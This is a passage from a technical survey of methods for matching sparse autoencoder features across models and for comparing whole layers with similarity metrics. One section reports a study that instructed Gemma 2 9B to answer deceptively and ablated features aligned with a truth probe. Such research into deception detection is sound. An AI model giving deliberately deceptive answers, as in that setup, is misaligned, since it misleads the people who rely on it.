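| Words beginning with "gu", such as "guarana" and "Gucci" | Gu followed by letters or syllables | gu- prefix |
| The word "lively" | energetic social activities and atmospheres | lively atmosphere |

A strict threshold on label similarity could reject the first and third rows, even though each row compares a feature with itself. A language model that compares labels can sometimes match ones that are worded differently. GPT-4.1 gave a similarity rating of 9 out of 10 to one of Song and colleagues' pairs, in which one label described the point in a function definition after the parameter list and the other described the curly brace that opens a function's body.

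The choice of labelling model affects the result. Meng and colleagues used another language model to judge whether their labels matched Neuronpedia's. In the earliest layer tested in each model, the labels matched for about 20% of features with a 1-billion-parameter model, 33% with a 4-billion-parameter model and 48% with a 27-billion-parameter model. Each model labelled features from its own SAE, so differences between the features may explain part of the gap.

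The prompt affects some methods more than others. Meng and colleagues saw only small differences when they reworded the prompt and retrained the model. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) found that the prompt mattered more for labels based on a feature's effects on output and labels that combined several kinds of evidence.

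The example texts can determine whether a feature gets a label. In some SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, up to 29% of features never fired on Neuronpedia's texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 such features and tried to activate them with new sentences and random combinations of words. They succeeded with 62% of the features from the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) and 9.1% of those from MLPs (the parts of a layer that process each token separately). A feature with no label may therefore be a working feature that needs different texts to activate it.

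When the example texts do activate a feature, changing them may matter less, since van der Ben and colleagues observed stable labels. Still, researchers comparing two sets of features should label both with the same model, prompt and texts. Otherwise, they may mistake differences in the labelling for differences between the features.

### What a feature responds to and what it promotes

A feature can have two accurate labels, one for what activates it and one for how it affects the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires mainly on text about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, the two labels suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but someone who compared only the labels would judge them unrelated.

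The researchers wrote labels in three ways, each time giving the evidence to a language model:

- **From inputs:** they collected the texts that activate the feature most strongly.
- **From the vocabulary:** they computed $w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(d)$, where $d$ is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns an activation vector into a score for every token. The highest and lowest entries of $w$ show which tokens the feature promotes and suppresses.
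- **From changes in output:** they amplified the feature on 32 random texts and recorded which tokens' scores changed most.

They then tested each label in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that fit the label and five that didn't, and the label passed if the first group activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature and, separately, two random features while the model wrote text. The label passed if a language model could use it to pick out the text written with the labeled feature amplified, which guessing would achieve a third of the time.

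Labels written from inputs did better than vocabulary labels on the input test, passing for 85.6% of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, compared with 71.2%. They did worse on the output test, passing 49.2% of the time for Gemma 2 residual stream features, compared with 56.5% for vocabulary labels. Labels that combined input and output evidence generally did best on both tests, although the researchers describe the output test as fairly noisy.

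They read and compared the input and vocabulary labels of 100 Gemma 2 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the vocabulary label was a more general version of the input label. For another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, and for 13% they had no clear connection. Comparing one feature's input label with another's output label could therefore miss a true match. Comparing only input labels could falsely match features that have different effects.

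Features can also have different input labels but similar effects. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang) calls one version of this "feature sharding", where several features in one SAE have nearly the same decoder direction but fire in different contexts. For example, the SAE might split the concept of colour into separate features for different grammatical positions.

In an SAE for Pythia-160M, researchers found one feature that fires around "the" and another that fires around possessives such as "whose". The cosine similarity is 0.74 between their decoder directions but only 0.21 between their encoder directions. On a sample of text, the features fired 316 and 57 times and coincided 7 times, an intersection over union of 0.019. When the researchers added each decoder direction to the model's activations on 18 prompts, the score of the token "aim" rose by 0.56 and 0.61 on average.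 The two directions' overall effects on the output had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

Among feature pairs with similar decoder directions, the two features fired at largely separate positions in about 21.5% of cases. In another 15.3%, one feature's positions mostly fell within the other's. Labels based on inputs would distinguish many of these pairs, while labels based on outputs might make them look the same.

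### Labels read from weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, also relate features to the model's vocabulary, but they label each feature with a list of tokens instead of having a language model write the label. They find the tokens a feature promotes from its decoder direction, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues do. They estimate which tokens activate it by comparing its encoder direction with the vectors that the model assigns to incoming tokens. One Gemma 2 feature, for example, promotes "trusted", "Trust", "distrust" and "mistrust".

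Many lists have no obvious theme, so Liu and Deng set three criteria. The top 10 tokens must have similar spellings, the model's vectors for those tokens must be similar, and the feature's scores must be concentrated on a few tokens. They set each threshold at the median for one chosen layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model for promoted tokens. The share of features that met all three criteria varied with depth:

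| Model | Tokens the feature promotes | Tokens that activate the feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.0% on average, higher in early and late layers than in the middle | Similar pattern |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.6% on average, with the same pattern | Similar pattern |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Near zero in early layers, over 50% in the last | Very high in early layers, negligible after the first third |

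Gemma 2 uses the same token vectors for input and output, which helps explain why its two columns look alike. Llama 3.1 8B uses separate vectors for each. Its early features mostly respond to input tokens, and its late features mostly promote output tokens.

The percentages depend on the thresholds, but the ranking of layers barely changed when the thresholds for promoted tokens were set anywhere between the 25th and 75th percentiles. A language model's judgements of which features had coherent token lists agreed closely with the criteria, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

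For most Gemma 2 features, then, a list of tokens is not a clear enough label to compare. In Llama's early layers, comparing the tokens that features promote would reveal little about whether the features are the same, even where comparing the tokens that activate them gives a clear answer.

### Labels from another model's verbaliser

Meng and colleagues trained a verbaliser, a language model that describes activation vectors in words. They add a feature's decoder direction to the verbaliser's activations at one layer while it reads a fixed prompt, and the later layers produce a label. Their best version agreed with Neuronpedia on 52.3% of a test sample of features held out of training, compared with 1.6% before training. Agreement was lower in late layers, falling from 48.1% at layer 16 to 24.5% at layer 53 with 12,000 training examples.

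Features with very different decoder directions can get similar labels. The verbaliser labelled one feature "lessons learned" and another "lessons", although the cosine similarity between their directions was only 0.09. Another pair got "recent events and time" and "recent events", with a cosine similarity of 0.18.

To use the verbaliser on a smaller model, Meng and colleagues ran both models on the same text and fitted a linear map $Wx + b$ from the smaller model's activations to the larger one's. Adding a feature's direction $d$ to an activation $x$ changes the output of the map by

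$$\big(W(x+d)+b\big) - \big(Wx+b\big) = Wd,$$

so the verbaliser receives $Wd$. For features from a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the mapped directions led to agreement with Neuronpedia on 18.2% of features, compared with 17.6% for a verbaliser trained on that model. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 32.8% and 37.6%. Most of the information that the verbaliser needs can therefore survive the mapping, at least between models from one family.

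In a small experiment posted on a forum in 2026, the author tried this across model families, using verbalisers that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 27B. The author fitted a linear map from Qwen's activations to Gemma's using 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, holding out a fifth for testing. On that fifth, the mapped and actual activations had a cosine similarity of 0.868. The author then mapped the decoder directions of 45 Qwen features, on topics such as war, music and cooking, and had Gemma's verbaliser describe them.

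The author embedded these descriptions and compared them with those from Qwen's own verbaliser. To account for the verbalisers' shared style, the author used each description's average similarity to Qwen's descriptions of the other features as a baseline. Similarity to Qwen's description of the same feature was 0.16 above this baseline, or 0.21 above it when the author mixed each direction with an average Gemma activation. The descriptions usually kept the topic but could change the details. For example, Gemma's verbaliser described a Qwen feature for food and recipes as being about mushrooms.

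The test uses only 45 features on varied topics, so a description can beat the baseline by getting the general subject right. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method could distinguish two cooking features. The test also doesn't compare a Qwen feature with a Gemma feature, because Gemma's verbaliser describes a direction translated from Qwen. It could produce a matching description even if Gemma had no feature in that direction.

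## Comparing features by what happens when they are removed

Engineers who want to repeat an edit with an SAE trained from another seed need a feature whose removal has the same effect as removing the original. They can test this directly by removing each feature separately and comparing how the model's output changes.

### Ablation and steering

Ablation takes away what a feature contributes. Feature $i$ adds $f_i(x)\,d_i$ to an SAE's reconstruction of the activation vector $x$, so researchers subtract that amount and let the model's later layers run on the result:

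$$x_{\text{ablated}} = x - f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Where the feature is silent, $f_i(x)$ is zero and nothing changes.

Steering adds the feature's direction at a strength $s$ that the researcher chooses:

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + s\,d_i$$

Steering works on any input, including those on which the feature never fires, so it tests only what the decoder direction does. Ablation also depends on when the feature fires and how strongly. Two features with the same decoder direction but different encoder directions have identical effects when steered at equal strength, but their ablation effects can be completely different.

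### A test of whether two removals match

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared ablations in two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. A vision encoder cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. Li trained five SAEs from different seeds on one layer of an encoder and sampled 128 features from each. The Hungarian algorithm, applied to decoder cosines, then gave each sampled feature a match in each of the other four SAEs, which makes 5 × 128 × 4 = 2,560 pairs. The test of a pair has four steps:

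1. Run a set of images through the unedited encoder and record every vector it returns after the last layer.
2. Ablate the feature and record the change in the output, $\delta$.
3. Restore the feature, ablate its match instead and record that change, $\delta'$.
4. Compare the two changes, summing over all the images:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

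A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. Because the formula uses squares, the difference between the two changes can be at most half the size of the original change. A match that has the same effect at half the strength just passes. If ablating the match had no effect, the error would be 1, so an error above 1 means that ablating the match reproduces the original change less accurately than making no edit.

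Li chose the bound, and the formula is not symmetric. When the match has half the feature's effect, the error is 0.25, but swapping their roles raises it to 1. The feature whose edit someone wants to reproduce should therefore go in the denominator.

### A cheaper error at the edited layer

The slow part of the test is running the later layers for every ablation. Li also calculates the same error at the edited layer, using what the two features add there instead of how the output changes. Let $z_t$ and $z'_t$ be the activations of the feature and its match on patch $t$. They add $z_t d$ and $z'_t d'$, and both decoder directions have length 1, so

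$$\frac{\sum_t \lVert z'_t d' - z_t d \rVert^2}{\sum_t z_t^2} = \frac{\sum_t z_t^2 + \sum_t z_t'^2 - 2\,(d \cdot d')\sum_t z_t z'_t}{\sum_t z_t^2}.$$

Three quantities determine the result:

- $c = d \cdot d'$, the decoder cosine
- $r = \sqrt{\sum_t z_t'^2 / \sum_t z_t^2}$, the strength of the match's activations relative to the feature's
- $\rho = \sum_t z_t z'_t \big/ \sqrt{\sum_t z_t^2 \sum_t z_t'^2}$, their agreement in firing, which is the score that Suvorikova and colleagues use to compare activations

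The last term of the numerator, divided by $\sum_t z_t^2$, is $2cr\rho$. This gives

$$\text{layer error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

If both features fire equally strongly, $r = 1$ and the error is $2 - 2c\rho$:

| Decoder cosine $c$ | Agreement in firing $\rho$ | Layer error | Result at a bound of 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 0.9 | 0.236 | Pass |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.40 | Fail |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.02 | Fail, and worse than removing nothing |

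The last pair would meet a cut-off of 0.7 on both measures, but adjusting the strength would not make it pass. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the lowest possible error is $1 - (c\rho)^2$, at $r = c\rho$, so a pair can pass only if $c\rho$ is at least $\sqrt{0.75}$, or about 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine below 0.87 therefore fails at the layer even if its two features fire in perfect agreement. The usual cut-off of 0.7 is far too lenient for carrying over an edit.

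### How many matches pass

Li measured the output error on 500 images that were not used to train the SAEs. The table also gives the number of strong matches, which are pairs whose encoder and decoder cosine similarities both exceed 0.7.

| Encoder, edited layer and SAE size | Matched pairs that pass, out of 2,560 | Strong matches that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 features | 304 (12%) | 304 of 512 |
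| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 features | 1,057 (41%) | 1,057 of 1,338 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 features | 1,790 (70%) | 1,790 of 2,016 |

Every pair that passed was a strong match, but 208 of the 512 strong matches at DINOv2 layer 6 failed. Another 500 images gave nearly the same totals. Changing the bound changes the shares but not their order. For example, the 12% becomes 7.5% at a bound of 0.1 and 16.3% at 0.5, while the 70% becomes 61.1% and 74.9%.

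Li developed the test on DINOv2 layer 11 with 6,144 features, where 41% of pairs passed. Each setting in the table changes one part of that setup. Switching to SigLIP made almost no difference to the pass rate, moving to an earlier layer cut it sharply, and halving the number of features raised it. The number of features active at once may partly explain these differences. It averaged 552 per vector in the setting with the lowest pass rate and 76 in the setting with the highest.

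Unrelated features did not pass in either of two controls. In the first, Li matched the sampled features to SAEs whose decoder directions had stayed at their random starting values, and none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. In the second, Li paired each feature with the match of a different feature from the same SAE, and none of the 4,608 pairs passed.

Feature splitting explains few of the failures. Li tested this by replacing the match with up to eight features chosen together, and then with a weighted sum of all the features in the other SAE. In the setting with 1,790 passes, these replacements raised the total to only 1,795 and 1,852, respectively.

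### The same directions with different firing

To check that the test depends on when a feature fires as well as on its direction, Li made an altered copy of each SAE. The copy kept every decoder direction but moved the encoder directions and thresholds to other features, so a feature that adds a direction for dogs might now fire on grass. Matching by decoder direction pairs each feature perfectly with its counterpart in the copy, since their decoder cosine is exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed the test. Li also made a copy that only reordered and rescaled the features, which leaves their contributions unchanged, and all 640 pairs passed.

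The layer error takes firing into account, so it predicts the result of the output test better than cosines do. Li compared it with a rule that requires a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71. The cosine rule was wrong on 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, while a rule requiring a layer error of at most 0.25 was wrong on 23 to 34. Li added the layer rule after seeing the main results, but it was still more accurate than the cosine rule on new images and on a second sample of features. At DINOv2 layer 6, the layer rule took about 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 seconds for the output test.

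Some of the remaining errors are borderline cases that change with the choice of images. To find one that doesn't, Li took eight pairs on which the layer error and the output error had repeatedly disagreed and tested them on 250 more images. The disagreement clearly persisted for one pair, from DINOv2 layer 11, which had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451.

The changes caused by ablating the feature and ablating its match pointed in less similar directions at the output than at the edited layer. The cosine between them, calculated from the published figures, fell from about 0.92 to 0.79. A difference in strength does not explain the extra error at the output, because ablating the match caused a change about 8% larger at both points. Only one more layer and a final rescaling step lie between those points, and the error was already 0.408 before the rescaling, so that layer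 produced most of the increase.

Wrongly accepting a pair is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because the researcher then keeps an edit that does something different, whereas a wrong rejection only leaves a match unused. Li therefore recommends screening pairs by layer error and running the output test on the edits that matter.

### Effects that change with the context

Ablating an SAE feature always moves the activation vector along the same line. The effect on the output can still vary, because the later layers combine the altered vector with everything else in the text. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this variation in Gemma 2 2B. They removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded the change $\Delta$ in the model's scores for every possible next token. For each feature, they then averaged the cosine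 over all pairs of contexts:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

$C$ is 1 if the removal always shifts the scores in the same direction. If it shifts them in one direction in two contexts and in exactly the opposite direction in two others, $C$ is −1/3, even though all four changes lie on one line. Hoang and colleagues used further tests to identify such cases, as well as features whose effects stay within a few directions.

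One study examined two groups of features across three SAEs. The features in one group help the model recall which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 features in this group with enough contexts to analyse, only 25 had a single consistent direction of effect, and 14 had effects that flipped between opposite directions. Depending on the SAE, between 14% and 36% had effects with some simpler structure, mostly confined to a few directions.

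The 239 features in the other group are active when the model copies words, follows rules or translates. Only three of them had a consistent direction. That makes sense for a feature involved in copying, which has to raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. The exact counts depend on the thresholds Hoang and colleagues chose, and all the SAEs come from one layer of one model.

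Comparing two features by their average effects is risky. A feature that raises a token's score by 2 in half of its contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half has an average effect of zero, the same as a feature that does nothing. Li's formula avoids this by subtracting one feature's effect from the other's on each image before summing.

### When the sign of a direction matters

Some matching scores, such as the consistency score of Song and colleagues, use the absolute value of each cosine, so they treat opposite directions as the same. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows how this can hide the difference between two features. It uses a toy network trained to compress 32 input properties into 8 numbers and then rebuild them. Because there were fewer numbers than properties, the network represented some pairs of properties by opposite directions along one line.

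An SAE trained on this network learned one feature for such a line. The absolute value of the feature's cosine with property 8, one of the properties on the line, was 0.9997. But the feature pointed in the opposite direction, towards property 1, and SAE activations cannot be negative. It fired on every test input that contained only property 1 and on none of the 500 that contained only property 8. Ablating it therefore had no effect on property 8.

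Steering suggested the opposite. When Bal subtracted the feature's direction, the network's output for property 8 rose by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. Using the correct sign is essential. In a separate check, steering a reversed match with the wrong sign had exactly zero effect, because the network's outputs can't fall below zero.

The SAE was good by ordinary standards, and two of the 22 properties the network represented had a match of this kind. Better training would not remove the problem, because the opposed directions belong to the network itself. It is unclear how common the problem is in real models. In a small trial on GPT-2, Bal found SAE features with a cosine of at least 0.5 for only 7 of 83 concepts, and one of those never fired on its concept.

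The layer error depends on the sign of $c$. Two equally strong features that point in opposite directions ($c = -1$) have an error of 2 if they never fire together ($\rho = 0$) and 4 if they always do ($\rho = 1$).

### Features that line up with a probe

Researchers also look for features by comparing them with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a concept from a model's activations. If the probe's weights are $w$, feature $i$ contributes $f_i(x)\,(w \cdot d_i)$ to the probe's score. The features with the largest $|w \cdot d_i|$ are not necessarily the ones the model itself uses for the concept, and two such features may do different jobs.

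Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this with a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B Instruct. They instructed the model to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true or false. They then ablated sets of 16 features, counted how often the answer changed, and measured the relative change in the probe's score.

| Features removed | Answers that changed | Change in the probe's score |
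| --- | --- | --- |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.002 |
| Features whose activations the answer is most sensitive to | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Features closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Features that rank high on both closeness and sensitivity | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's score, allowing for how strongly they fire | 17.6% | 0.399 |

Removing the features closest to the probe's direction moved the probe's score more than three times as much as removing those that ranked high on both lists, but changed only half as many answers. The direction itself affects the model's answers, since removing all of it changed 18.1% of them, but the features nearest to it account for only a small part of that effect.

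One reason is that $w \cdot d_i$ does not include how strongly a feature fires. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a typical activation of 0.1 contributes 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 5 contributes 1.5. This can't be the whole explanation, because removing the 16 closest features took away 13.9% of the activation vector's length, compared with 5.7% for the set that ranked high on both lists. Evidently it also matters whether the later layers use what a feature adds.

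The result comes from one layer of one model on one task. A change of answer also doesn't show that a feature controls honesty. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the features that ranked high on both lists changed 90 answers, and 86 of those changed from "True" to "False", whether or not that was correct.

### Backup mechanisms

A component can be important even if removing it has little effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which removing one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, increased the effect of another, and this partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but imperfect and noisy compensation in several models.

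Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of the apparent repair after a component is removed comes from other components that were already counteracting it. Suppose one component adds 10 to the score of the right answer and a later component responds by subtracting 4. Removing the earlier component also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 6. The later component is following the same rule as before, even though the smaller drop makes it look as if something has replaced the missing 4.

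To test this, they weakened a signal in four language models by degrees and measured what later components contributed to a true-or-false answer. Their account predicts a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 when the signal is intact, 0 when it is gone and −1 when it is reversed. In the example above, "own" is 0 and $\gamma$ is −4, so the later component contributes −4, then 0, then +4. These values lie on a straight line, whereas a backup that switched on only after a loss would produce a bend. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions at values in between fairly well. But the researchers chose components connected with words for truth and falsity, so the results don't rule out real backups elsewhere.

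The problem is less serious when both features come from SAEs trained on the same layer of one model, because the same later components respond to both removals. Between models, two features with the same role could have ablation effects of 6 and 10 just because only one model has a later component that offsets the removal. The effect also depends on the method of ablation. Researchers may set a component to zero, to its average value or to its value on some other input, and Ahmad and colleagues point out that these remove different amounts of the signal. Two features' effects are therefore comparable only if both were ablated the same way.

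### Unnatural states and equal effects

An intervention can also put a network into a state that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with activations that fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of the point (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Ablation can have a similar effect when two features always fire together, because removing one leaves a combination that never occurs in normal use.

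Some of these departures are harmless because they don't affect the later layers. Others activate pathways that the network doesn't ordinarily use, which can even produce the output the researcher expected. Two removals could then have matching effects for reasons unrelated to what the features normally do. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that real networks have no record of which interventions succeeded for the right reason. Strong steering calls for particular caution, and Grant and colleagues cite experiments that multiplied feature values by as much as 15.

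Features can also differ and still have equal effects. If the next step of the computation multiplies the activations by a matrix $W$, and $v$ is a vector for which $Wv = 0$, then

$$W(x + v) = Wx + Wv = Wx.$$

Two features whose contributions differ only by such vectors look different at the edited layer but are interchangeable after it. Later layers can also shrink a difference without removing it. At DINOv2 layer 6, the layer error gave the wrong answer for 42 pairs on new images, and 34 of them failed at the layer but passed at the output. These pairs are usable for engineers who only want to carry over an edit, but are weaker evidence that the two features are the same inside the network, where their contributions still differ.

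Whether two effects count as equal also depends on how much of the output researchers record. Two ablations that flip the same true-or-false answers could have different effects on the rest of what a model writes. In the setting with the most passes, Li repeated the test using only the single vector that DINOv2 provides to summarise an image, instead of the full output. As a result, 47 pairs changed from passing to failing and 34 changed from failing to passing.

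## Comparing whole layers with similarity metrics

Researchers can't always pair the features of two networks. Even SAEs trained on the same layer share only some of their features, although the unshared ones may span much the same subspace. Researchers also compare whole layers, using a similarity metric that computes one score from two sets of activations. They can use this score to test whether networks trained from different seeds end up with similar layers, or to find which layer of a shallow network corresponds to which layer of a deep one.

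### Two tables of activations

To compare two layers, we first run both networks on the same $n$ inputs. The first layer's activations form a table $X$ with $n$ rows and $p_1$ columns, and the second layer's form a table $Y$ with $n$ rows and $p_2$ columns. Each row is the activation vector for one input, and each column contains one neuron's activations across all inputs. Row 5 of $X$ corresponds to row 5 of $Y$ because both come from the same input, but column 5 of $X$ has no particular connection with column 5 of $Y$.

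The inputs don't have to be identical, as long as they correspond. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compared vision models with language models by giving one an image and the other its caption. Researchers usually subtract each column's average before comparing layers, so that constant offsets don't affect the result.

Suppose two layers with two neurons each process four sentences:

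| Sentence | Layer X | Layer Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal French | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |
| Informal French | (2, −1) | (2, −3) |
| Formal English | (−2, 1) | (−2, 3) |
| Informal English | (−2, −1) | (−2, −3) |

Layer Y is a copy of layer X with the second neuron's activations multiplied by three. In both layers, the first neuron separates French from English and the second separates formal from informal. But the formal French sentence is closest to the informal French one in X and to the formal English one in Y.

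Whether these are the same representation depends on which differences matter. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such metrics, define two representations as equivalent relative to a set of changes, and argue that a metric should be unaffected by exactly those changes. Three sets are especially important:

- **Rotations and reflections**, which include reordering the neurons and keep all distances between inputs the same.
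- **Uniform scaling**, which multiplies every activation by the same positive number.
- **Invertible linear maps**, which include any mixing or stretching of the neurons that another linear map could undo.

### Canonical correlation and SVCCA

The statistician Harold Hotelling introduced canonical correlation analysis (CCA) in 1936. It looks for a weighted sum of X's neurons and a weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then looks for another such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it has $p$ pairs, where $p$ is the smaller of the two widths. The score is often the average correlation:

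$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \text{corr}(Xw_i,\; Yv_i), \qquad \text{CCA} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \rho_i$$

In the example, the two language neurons have a correlation of 1. So do the two formality neurons, because stretching a list of numbers doesn't change its correlations. The score is therefore 1, and it would still be 1 after any other invertible linear map.

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) added a step before CCA to remove noise. It reduces each layer to its main principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most, usually keeping enough of them to explain 99% of the variance. The smaller direction accounts for 20% of the variance in X and 31% in Y, so both directions are kept and SVCCA also gives 1. An extreme stretch could push a direction below the cut-off, so an invertible linear map leaves the SVCCA score unchanged only if the same directions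 are kept.

There is a good argument for ignoring these maps. If the next layer multiplies the activations by weights $W$, and someone replaces $X$ with $XA$, then replacing $W$ with $A^{-1}W$ leaves the result unchanged:

$$(XA)(A^{-1}W) = XW$$

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, object on two grounds to metrics that ignore all invertible linear maps. The first, a practical one, is that these metrics generally can't tell two layers apart if both have at least as many neurons as there are inputs. With 1,000 images and 2,048 neurons in each layer, weighted sums of either layer's neurons can reproduce any pattern over the images, so even unrelated layers correlate perfectly.

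Their second objection is that scale carries information. Training by gradient descent is sensitive to stretching, and simple linear networks learn first along the directions with the most variance. Networks trained from different seeds also tend to have similar large principal components. A metric that ignores stretching scores two networks that agree only in their largest components the same as two that agree only in their smallest. Rotation, by contrast, preserves the distances between inputs and, in the linear case, doesn't affect training.

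### RSA and linear CKA

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids matching neurons altogether. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced it in neuroscience in 2008 to compare measurements with no common units, such as brain recordings and model activations. It has two steps:

1. Within each layer, compute the distance between every pair of inputs.
2. Correlate the two lists of distances, $d_X$ and $d_Y$, usually by rank:

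$$\text{RSA}(X,Y) = \text{Spearman}(d_X, d_Y)$$

The four sentences make six pairs, two of each kind:

| Pair of sentences | Distance in X | Distance in Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same language, different formality | 2 | 6 |
| Same formality, different language | 4 | 4 |
| Different in both | 4.47 | 7.21 |

The first two kinds swap places between X and Y, and the rank correlation is 0.5. With the Euclidean distances used here, RSA ignores rotation, uniform scaling and any other distortion that keeps the distances in the same order. The original version instead compared inputs by the correlation between their activation patterns, and a rotation can change that correlation.

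Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares the inputs within each layer first, but uses dot products in place of distances. It comes from earlier machine learning research, and Kornblith and colleagues proposed it as a way to compare networks. For centred data, the linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The same number results from writing out all the dot products between inputs in each layer and taking the cosine similarity of the two lists. In X, the formal French sentence has dot products of 5, 3, −3 and −5 with the four sentences, counting itself. In Y they are 13, −5, 5 and −13. The other sentences give the same numbers in a different order, so one row is enough:

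$$\text{CKA} = \frac{5\times13 - 3\times5 - 3\times5 + 5\times13}{\sqrt{68 \times 388}} \approx 0.62$$

A CKA score stays the same when a layer's activations are rotated or uniformly scaled, but changes when some directions are stretched more than others. Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA closely resembles a version of CCA that weights each direction by the variance it explains.

### Procrustes distance

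Procrustes distance measures how far apart the two sets of points remain after the best possible rotation or reflection $Q$ of one of them:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q}\,\lVert XQ - Y\rVert_F$$

Peter Schönemann published a general solution in 1966, which gives the minimum without a search:

$$d^2 = \lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\,\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*$$

The last term is the sum of the singular values of $X^\top Y$, which measure how much the matrix stretches space in different directions. In the example, no rotation improves the fit, and each of the four points in X is 2 away from its counterpart in Y, so $d^2 = 4 \times 2^2 = 16$. The formula gives the same value, $20 + 52 - 2 \times 28 = 16$. To ignore uniform scaling as well, researchers first divide each table by its overall size $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$. The squared distance then ranges from 0 to 2, and in this example it is 0.26.

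If one layer is narrower, researchers can add columns of zeros to it, as *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) explains.

Procrustes distance also obeys the triangle inequality, so if network A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C. This matters for clustering many networks. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) tested an older way of turning correlations into distances. Of 100,000 random pairs of networks, 10,128 were involved in violations of the triangle inequality.

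### Mutual nearest neighbours

Huh and colleagues first tried CKA on their models and found only a very weak trend towards similarity. They considered it too strict for their purpose, because it takes account of how far apart unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. They therefore used a variant of earlier neighbour-based scores. For each input $i$, they find the $k$ nearest other inputs in each layer, $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and compute the average share that the two sets have in common:

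$$m_k(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

For $k = 1$, the example scores 0 because every sentence has a different nearest neighbour in the two layers. For $k = 2$, it scores 1 because every sentence has the same two nearest neighbours in both layers, and their order doesn't count. Rotation, uniform scaling and any other change that preserves the neighbour sets don't affect the score.

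The score therefore depends on $k$ and on the number of inputs. Huh and colleagues used $k = 10$ with 1,024 pairs of images and captions, and found that better language models were more similar to vision models. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison on collections of up to a million pairs, and this trend weakened as the collections grew. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,024 inputs but only the nearest 0.001% of a million, so a high score on the larger collection requires agreement on much finer distinctions. The score expected by chance also changes with the number of inputs.

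### Choosing a metric by purpose

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks criteria for similarity by strength. If two layers agree on all distances up to scale, they also agree on the order of the distances and on every set of neighbours. The reverse is not true. For example, three inputs might lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line in one layer, and at 0, 1 and 10 in the other. The order of the distances is the same, so RSA and mutual nearest neighbours both give 1, but CKA gives 0.94.

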